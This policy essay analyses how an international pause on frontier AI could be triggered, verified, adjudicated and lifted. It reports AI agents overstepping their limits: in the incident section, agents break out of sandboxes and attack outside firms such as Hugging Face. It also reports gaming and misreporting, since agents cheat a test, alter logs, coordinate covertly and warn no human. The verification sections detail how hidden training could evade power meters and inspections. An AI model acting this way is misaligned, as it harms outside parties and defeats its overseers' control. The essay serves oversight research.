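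A trigger should be more sensitive the more harm a missed danger would do compared with an unnecessary pause. If an unnecessary pause does harm F, a missed danger does harm M, and the danger is real with probability p, pausing is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M). If a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary pause, the parties should pause once the probability of danger exceeds about 5%. A two-week pause does much less harm than a year-long one, so it makes sense to start with a short pause on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it.

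**Capability.** Whether a capability trigger fires may depend on which test the drafters choose. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased system, Model 2, that only the company's staff use. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A trigger based on the general index would probably not have fired for Model 2, while one based on research ability might have. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on the research test, 4.5 points above Mythos 5, so a difference of that size may not mean much.

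**AI's share of the research.** In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company produced the figure by having its own models rate the work. People still supervised Claude in the work it led.

The speed of the rise matters more here than the level. If February's share is taken as 1%, the odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose from 1 to 99 in February to about 1 to 3 in August. At that rate, Claude would lead half the work less than two months after August, and 90% after five and a half months. Two readings are too few to establish a curve, but on these numbers Claude would reach a trigger set at 50% only a few weeks after one set at 30%.

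It would also be an easy trigger to dispute. Claude rated its own contribution, and a company that wanted a lower number could break projects into smaller pieces and have a person choose each one. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. It plans to have outside evaluators monitor them, but the first attempt at an outside assessment had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. A treaty that required a pause at 25% would have started a dispute in September that might still be unresolved.

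*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. That seems right, since the pause is mainly meant to address the danger of recursive self-improvement, and AI's share of development work measures that more directly than any other trigger.

**A sudden acceleration.** The parties could also watch for a change in speed, and OpenAI's pretraining loss offers a real case to try this on. The curve bends in February 2026, and Cotra and Denain calculate that it has been 7.1 times as steep since then. Any reasonable trigger for acceleration would have fired. Several people doubt that it should have:

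- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once.
- The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, as Don't Worry About the Vase reports. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.
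- Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why two capability indexes show no matching break. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output.
- nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, points out that OpenAI's capability scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have reached, a year later, a speed-up that OpenAI had already had.

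Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also got different results from different measures. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, but the fourth, built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none.

If gw is right, the bend wrongly suggested that AI was improving itself, but the models had still become better at prediction very quickly. An agreement meant to give safety work time to keep up should therefore respond to the speed and leave the cause for the inquiry afterwards. Ord's objection is more serious, because a measurement error would mean there was nothing to respond to. A second measure would help catch such an error.

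**A missing safety case.** A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Using one as a trigger shifts the burden of proof to the developer, since work stops unless the developer can produce a good one. Anthropic's August risk report comes close to being a safety case, and Mowshowitz's reading of it gives a fair idea of what a reviewer would face. Many of the report's claims depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report concedes that they would fail if that claim were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but the evidence comes from tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't.

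He also noticed that Anthropic had reworded its risk thresholds, and that the one for novel biological weapons had become narrower. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in some apparently harmless way, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He also expects that a company would hold back an obviously dangerous model that crossed no threshold. Such discretion may be sensible management, but it would not work in a treaty, where the other parties need to know in advance what will happen.

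No single trigger looks reliable enough to justify stopping an industry. Suppose each of the five triggers has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 70% chance of catching a real danger. If any one of them could start a pause, the system would catch nearly every danger but raise a false alarm in 41% of years. Requiring two would cut false alarms to 8% of years and still catch 97% of real dangers. These figures assume that the triggers fail independently, which is optimistic when the same company supplies the data for most of them. Even so, they support requiring two triggers for a long pause and one for a short halt.

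### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is the best available test of an incident trigger. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated it and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI released its own technical report, and *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) summarises both.

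OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, many of them on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent worked separately in a closed environment, and some of the test's problems had no legitimate solution. But since May, agents had been using a shared store of software packages as an unofficial message board. About 1,200 agents found it during the July runs, and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test.

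Between 8 and 20 July, agents got out of OpenAI's systems and into those of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They used a message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Some worked on the attack, while others altered logs or tried to access the program that scored them. The agents gave messages on the board roughly the same authority as instructions from a developer.

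The explainer site *The Hugging Face Incident* counts at least twenty transcripts in which an agent considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three transcripts contain reasoning about warning a human. METR looked for any agent that had tried to warn one and found none. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered the message board only after the attack, although the messages were on its own computers in something close to plain English.

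Whether this should have started a pause depends on how the trigger defines "serious". Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident would not have met a trigger based on deaths or dollars. But agents left their permitted environment, attacked outsiders without instructions and coordinated with one another, and their developer did not notice for about two months. That would easily have met a trigger based on behaviour. Behaviour is the better basis, because the same conduct by more capable agents could do enormous harm, and a trigger based on harm would then come too late.

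It is harder to say who should have stopped. If one company's accident halts every company in several countries, careful developers have to stop because of careless ones, and everyone has a strong reason to hide accidents. But Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and the evidence supports him. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had missed. Mowshowitz writes that in one evaluation a model had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites on three of them.

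Under a workable rule, the developer that has the incident would stop the affected work at once, every other party would search its own records within a fixed period, and a joint pause would follow if the search found the same fault elsewhere. That rule would probably have produced a short joint pause in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work then, but separately and on terms they chose.

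### What a delay costs

Even after a perfect trigger, people still have to argue about what it means, decide, and shut things down, and capabilities keep growing in the meantime. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every D months, a delay of d months multiplies it by 2^(d/D). The June essay puts D at four. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised figures, gives about three and a half for recent models, down from an older estimate of seven.

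| Time from signal to stop | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 3.3 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10.8 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The drafters can use the same formula to set the trigger. Suppose they want to stop before models can handle tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that the doubling time is four months. If stopping takes one month, they can wait until models reach 135 hours. If it takes six months, the trigger has to be 57 hours, and if it takes a year, 20 hours. That is only slightly above the minimum of 16 hours that METR found for Mythos Preview. A slow process therefore forces the parties to act much earlier, on much weaker evidence, to get the same protection.

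In 2026, outsiders learned the facts only after long delays. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out five weeks after the attack ended and nearly four months after agents began using the message board. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. OpenAI published its loss figures about nine months after the bend in the curve, enough time for task length to grow nearly fivefold. Negotiating a pause from scratch would add to these delays.

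This is the main argument for agreeing the terms in advance. The parties can settle definitions, evidence and the order of shutdown while nothing is at stake, so that they only have to establish the facts when a possible trigger occurs. Terms written early will sometimes be wrong, and Mowshowitz accepts that companies must be able to relax rules that turn out to be too strict, but he wants the bar for changes to be much higher once an event is pending. A treaty could do the same by allowing amendments only at scheduled reviews and not applying them to a trigger that had already been met.

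### What the time is for

Amodei wrote in September that the question about a pause had always been "*what would you do with the extra time*?" He answers that developers should study today's models, which misbehave in informative ways, and use what they learn to align and safeguard the next ones. Outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology.

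*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, gives a similar list: addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not say how to judge whether the time had been well used.

Some of these goals can be tested. For oversight, evaluators could plant known faults in copies of a model and see whether the developer's monitoring catches them within a day. Monitoring that caught only 95% of faults would catch 59 in a row just under 5% of the time, so a clean run of 59 is decent evidence that the monitoring catches more than 95%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but a developer that can't find even those is not ready to resume. Public deliberation has no comparable test, so the most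 an agreement can do is allow a fixed amount of time for it.

### How a pause ends

The simplest way to end a pause is to fix its length in advance. If the parties agree to stop for six months, for example, the pause ends without further agreement. Governments may find it easier to join a pause that they know will end. But the pause would end even if the alignment work were unfinished, and a developer could spend the six months preparing its next training run.

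Ending a pause only on proof of safety ties the ending to the pause's purpose. It also gives developers a commercial reason to work on safety, because they can't resume until they succeed. OpenAI's common limits would work this way. As Kaplan describes them, each is tied to a particular milestone in oversight, so a single rule contains both the trigger and the lifting condition. But nobody knows how long the proof would take. Lifland and his colleagues expect the work to need many years, and a pause that depends on proof could become permanent without anyone choosing that.

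If the parties vote, how long the pause lasts depends mostly on the default. Any party can end the pause if extending it requires unanimity, or prolong it indefinitely if ending it does. Suppose five parties each have an independent 80% chance of favouring an extension. All five agree only 33% of the time, and they agree to two extensions in a row 11% of the time. A simple majority agrees 94% of the time. A pause that needs everyone's consent every six months is therefore unlikely to last a year, even among parties that mostly want it.

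The best design would probably give the pause a fixed term. A developer or country could resume earlier if the adjudicator accepted its proof of safety, and a majority could extend the term only if it named the test that remained unmet.

### The jump on resumption

If developers keep buying chips and looking for better algorithms during a pause, the first model after it could be far more capable than the last one before it. Suppose that during a one-year pause on training runs, a developer's computing power grows fourfold and its algorithms improve sixfold, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues. Its first new run would then be equivalent to one with 24 times the old computing power. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised the same problem about limits on pretraining, since developers could use that time to find better ways to train.

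OpenAI may already be an example. On gw's account, it went through something like an accidental two-year pause in scaling up pretraining, and this year's steep fall in loss came at the end of it. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate. This doesn't refute gw, because the old rate was slow partly due to the stall, but it does suggest that a jump can be large.

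The usual reply is that the jump only returns developers to where they would have been anyway. Without a pause, the developer in the example would have had the same 24-fold increase in effective computing power after a year, and people would have had a year less to prepare. With a pause, the developer would probably end up somewhat behind that level, because it couldn't use new frontier models to speed up its research. If the pause also restricted experiments, so that algorithms improved only twofold, the jump would be eightfold instead of 24-fold.

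This reply is mostly right, but it leaves out the intermediate models. Without a pause, developers would have built several, each giving them a chance to find faults before building the next. After a pause, they would skip these and build the last one directly. Rivals may also use the pause to catch up in hardware, which would make the race closer when it restarts.

A staged restart deals with most of this. If each new run may use at most three times the effective computing power of the last, a developer needs three steps to scale up 24-fold, and evaluators can test the model after each one. The drafters would have to write the stages into the original agreement, because developers with idle chips will not want to negotiate them when the pause ends.

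### Who rules

Someone has to decide whether a trigger has fired and whether a lifting condition has been met. There are four obvious candidates:

| Adjudicator | Speed | Information | Legitimacy | Resistance to veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies | Hours or days | Complete about their own models, poor about rivals' | Weak, because each profits from its own ruling | None, since any company can carry on |
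| A national regulator | Weeks, or less with emergency powers | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong at home and weak abroad | Good against companies, none against other governments |
| A panel of evaluators | Days, if they already work inside | Detailed, but companies may limit what they publish | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Weak unless their finding takes effect automatically |
| An international body | Months, unless the treaty sets a deadline | Whatever its members supply | The strongest across borders | Depends on the voting rule |

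Companies can act fastest. OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the July incident, sooner than any outside body could have acted. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a problem even if Amodei is sincere. Neither Anthropic nor a Chinese developer would accept the other's ruling that the pause was over. Internal checks help only if someone uses them, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to order an outside review of the August risk report.

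Evaluators have the best combination of speed and information, but METR's work at Anthropic exposed a limit. METR could freely state its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had redacted the evidence, but it couldn't show most of that evidence to anyone else. This may be acceptable for a public report, but it isn't enough for a ruling that has to persuade a rival government to halt its own companies, because that government would have to trust a few people whose evidence it can't see. An international panel would need members from each participating country, all with access to the unredacted material and bound to keep it secret.

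No candidate does well in every column, so it makes sense to split the job. Evaluators could decide the factual question of whether a trigger's terms have been met, and a short halt would follow automatically. Governments would then have a fixed number of days to cancel or extend it. To prevent a single country from blocking it, the treaty could let the halt stand unless nearly all governments voted against it.

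The World Trade Organization has used such a rule since 1995. Its members adopt the rulings of its dispute panels unless every member, including the winner, objects. This removed the loser's veto over rulings, but appointments to the organization's appeals body still required consensus. The United States blocked them, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A pause agreement would need to protect both its evaluators' findings and their appointments from a veto, perhaps by keeping each evaluator in office until a successor arrives.

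## Checking chips, data centres and hidden training runs

Whoever rules on a pause needs evidence that everyone has stopped. In its June essay, Anthropic asked for verification, a higher standard than detectability.

Good detection lets a government partly verify that the other side is complying. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is secretly training a model, and that their intelligence agencies would notice such a project 80% of the time. If the agencies notice nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If they would notice only 30% of the time, it falls only to about 15%, and few presidents would hold American companies to a pause at those odds. A government can improve detection on its own, with satellites and spies, but to get much below 5% it will probably need the other side's cooperation.

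### Hiding a data centre and hiding its work

The essay claims that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. That is true of the work inside a data centre, but mostly false of a large data centre itself.

A frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips, with power and cooling to match. Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how the look of a site changes with its size:

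| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Far too much cooling for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about it |

A large project also needs people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Technicians, builders and suppliers would also know about a secret site.

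A missile silo has only one purpose, so finding one is enough to know what it is for, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. An inspector therefore has to look for hidden sites and also check what the chips at known sites are doing, and the two jobs need different tools.

### The missile treaty as a precedent

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Inspectors checked each side's declarations of its missiles, launchers and bases against what they found on site, and watched the missiles being destroyed.

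For 13 years, inspectors could also inspect designated sites that had once produced the missiles. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors monitored the perimeter and gates around the clock. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the vehicles or the factory.

Talks on these missiles began in 1981, so the treaty took six years. But the two governments had been negotiating nuclear limits since 1969, and in 1972 they had agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Anthropic's "decades" fairly describes how long the trust took to build, but it fits the equipment less well, because much of that consisted of scales and fences.

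The treaty had no expiry date, but its inspections ended in 2001, before the dispute over the Russian missile began. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the limits. A pause on AI would need inspections for as long as it lasted.

The comparison fails in two ways. The treaty banned a type of object, so one banned missile was proof of a violation, whereas a pause would leave most chips in place and restrict only their use. A missile also has to leave the factory on a truck, but a finished model can be sent out of a data centre over a cable. The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 400 gigabytes and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

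Nuclear safeguards are a closer parallel, because reactors keep running while inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspecting private companies also has a precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

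### Finding the chips

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where resold or smuggled chips went | Usable now |
| Registers of chip locations | What each country admits to having | Whatever it leaves out | Usable now; chips that report their own location need better security |
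| Satellite and power data | Where the sites above about 10 MW are | Smaller sites, and the work at any site | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether they are on | What running chips compute | Usable now, with permission |
| Devices on or beside the chips | What the chips ran, or that they could not train | Tampering by the owner | Years away in robust form |
| Re-running declared work | That declared jobs ran as described | Jobs nobody declared | Needs data centres that both sides trust |
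| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Anything insiders keep secret | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends prioritising tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, because the chip supply chain depends on so few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could count nearly every new chip. China's chip industry is growing, so some of those plants would have to be Chinese.

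Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for, and even a complete record of new production would not cover them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million untraced. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

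A register of chip locations starts with what each owner declares, and the chips could in principle be used to confirm it. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. But an owner who extracts the key can put it in a cheap device at the declared address and use the chip elsewhere.

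Satellites are good at finding large sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an open-source image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. A steady load of 10 MW also stands out in a utility's electricity records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who tries to conceal a site might be able to hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

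Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start visiting declared sites at once, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are moved. Inspectors inside a building could easily confirm that it is a data centre, but they couldn't tell what the chips were computing by looking at them.

### Checking what the chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering, which depend on people.

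Features built into chips could give the most detail. A chip could keep a protected log of its work, for example, or refuse to start without approved software. But an inspector would have to trust a chip that the other side owns and may have modified. External devices avoid some of this problem, and inspectors could add some of them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks. Inspectors would need other methods to check whether the declared work was permitted.

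Limiting the connections between chips may be simpler than logging their work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. In conventional training, groups working on the same model have to exchange updates to its weights at every step. For a model with 200 billion parameters, each update could be 400 gigabytes, which would take about 36 hours to send over a link of 25 megabits a second. Answering customers takes far less bandwidth, because even at 100,000 tokens a second, the group's text would take up only about 3 megabits a second.

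The limit would stop ordinary pretraining, but it would do less against newer methods that exchange updates much less often. It would also do less against reinforcement learning, because generating practice attempts looks a lot like serving customers.

Power meters have the attraction that the owner can't fake the reading if inspectors control the meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much work an owner could still hide. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, the number format and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. Apart from some slack in cooling and idle power, the energy reading allows hidden work of up to

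h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

as a share of the machine's capacity. Here h is the share that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly need, and r_hidden is the energy for a hidden one. Suppose declared work uses half the capacity and could need anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy per operation, while hidden work needs 0.5. The owner runs the declared work at 0.8, the inspector has to allow for 1.2, and the difference pays for hidden work equal to 40% of capacity.

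For Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case bound on hidden work of 116% of capacity. The bound can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule they constructed hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when the inspector had extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions. At a site with 100,000 chips, 5.9% is as much raw computing as 5,900 chips running at full capacity.

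Using a meter to check that a data centre has stopped is much easier than using one to check that it is doing only what its owner declared. If the chips are supposed to be off, h in the formula is zero and there is no declared work that could hide undeclared work, so nearly all the ambiguity disappears.

If the chips stay on, inspectors can re-run a random sample of declared jobs and compare the results. They need a data centre that both sides trust with the code and data, and none exists yet. They also have to account for chip time that the checked jobs don't explain. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If checked jobs explain 95% of those hours, the other 5% is enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of full speed. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 5% would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, so the unexplained share has to be smaller at larger sites.

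### Relying on insiders

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can expose violations that no device would detect, such as a false declaration. They work better when more people know the secret. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18% for one known to 20.

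AI is reducing the number of people a hidden project needs, because the project can leave most of its research to AI agents. METR found no agent that had tried to warn a human during the attack on Hugging Face. Insiders in an authoritarian country also risk far worse than losing their jobs. So intelligence and whistleblowers are useful now, but a treaty that relied on them would weaken as AI improved.

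### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, combined many of these methods in a complete draft treaty. Its aim is more ambitious than Anthropic's: to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they say could take decades. The main numbers, which they present as best guesses, are these:

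| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Forbidden above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |
| Training that needs approval | Anything above 10²² FLOP |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Register of larger clusters | Due within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
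| Moving chips | Approval, with 14 days' notice |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country |

The training limit is low because Scher and colleagues wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, and other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead only with methods from an approved list. The developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.

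Companies would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would have to house them in monitored buildings. New chips would go straight from the factory into monitoring, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. The draft also forbids research that would make powerful AI much cheaper to train. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers, following their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. If nobody could verify what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This is probably the most useful clause for a near-term pause, because it doesn't depend on new inventions.

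The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, with a technical body under it. Every council decision would need consensus, including the decision to inspect a suspected site, so each country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Because the AI council would have only two members, it would have to let either one order an inspection.

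The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 chips. But in an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect the search to reach clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They expect the rest to take until the second year, so even honest governments would miss the deadline.

A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows other countries to sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the parties agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Its precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

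Those were attacks by nuclear-armed states on a country without nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine the United States bombing a data centre near Shanghai on the same reasoning, so the threat is credible mainly against smaller countries. Between the United States and China, the realistic penalty is that the other side resumes development. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which each country could permanently disable the other's chips remotely, but they left it out of the draft.

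### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of that speed. The cluster performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁸, operations a second. It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days. Clusters of other sizes take proportionally more or less time:

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
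|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

Scher and colleagues get two years instead of five for 16 chips to reach 10²⁴, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

The drafters can use the same calculation to set the size above which a cluster must be registered. To stop anyone from reaching the limit in secret during a one-year pause, the register has to include every cluster of more than about 7,900 chips for a limit of 10²⁶, 790 for 10²⁵, and 79 for 10²⁴. A longer pause lowers these figures in proportion.

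Of these, only the 7,900-chip cluster is close to the size that satellites can reliably find. But that cluster corresponds to the 10²⁶ limit, which would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. With a 10²⁵ limit, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites that resemble hotels.

These calculations also determine how often inspectors must visit. Updating a register every 90 days is too slow, because the hidden cluster performs 3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Visits on fixed dates let the owner prepare. If inspectors come at random, on average once every 29 days, a run of 10²⁵ operations has a 37% chance of finishing without a visit. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a visit about every ten days on average. Inspectors who arrive on day 30, just after the run has finished, can seize the chips, but the weights may already have been copied elsewhere.

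Frequent visits help only at sites inspectors know about. If a country has 300 suspicious buildings and one contains the cluster, inspectors choosing at random would have only a 7% chance of finding it each year with the draft agreement's 20 inspections. Within the first week or two, they need good leads from sales records, power data or insiders.

A schedule that works at the start of a pause may fail later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI but keep adding chips, with computing power doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, it would need only 5.7 months. In the example, monitoring good enough to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the parties once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving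 the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 32, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses. But a hidden run would get shorter over time with different numbers too. If a country hides a fixed share of a chip stock that doubles every six months, the 29-day run takes about 14 days after six months and 7 days after a year. A pause of more than a year therefore needs either inspections that speed up as it goes on or a cap on new chips, which the draft agreement allows the council to impose.

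### What inspectors would still miss

All these calculations assume a fixed compute limit, but the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, so inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks, because inspectors can still watch chips they have already found.

Spreading a run over many sites makes it even harder to find. The hidden 10,000 chips could sit in 625 groups of 16, each too small to need registering on its own. This would be illegal, because the draft agreement counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, but an inspector would have to discover the connection. Slow links between sites would reduce the run's speed somewhat, and the owner would need many more accomplices.

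Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear whether training over slow connections could keep up with the frontier. At that time, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that was pretrained over the internet. If its developers followed the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, training it took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is well below the frontier but above the level at which the draft agreement requires approval.

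*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this trend continues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also reports the argument of a critic, Mueller, that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Mueller's objection seems too strong for the next few years, when frontier training will still depend on scarce chips from a few factories, but it could become right if ordinary computers were ever enough to train frontier models.

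Small experiments are a more immediate gap. The draft agreement leaves training below 10²² FLOP unmonitored, and under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 chips can complete a run of that size every week. A few researchers could use such runs to look for better algorithms, and no satellite or power meter would detect them. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but its enforcement depends largely on interviews and informants.

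The draft's focus on training is also dated. Scher and colleagues chose it in August 2025, when they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much just by running. A year later, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research. A country could now comply with every training limit while thousands of copies of an existing model worked on the next one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring what models do is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

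### How long a workable system would take

A crude system could start within weeks. Governments already know where most of the largest data centres are, and inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and confirm that selected halls are switched off. That might be enough for a short pause among a few developers whose sites are known. Switching off the halls would also shut down useful services, unless the owners moved them to other sites that accepted closer checks.

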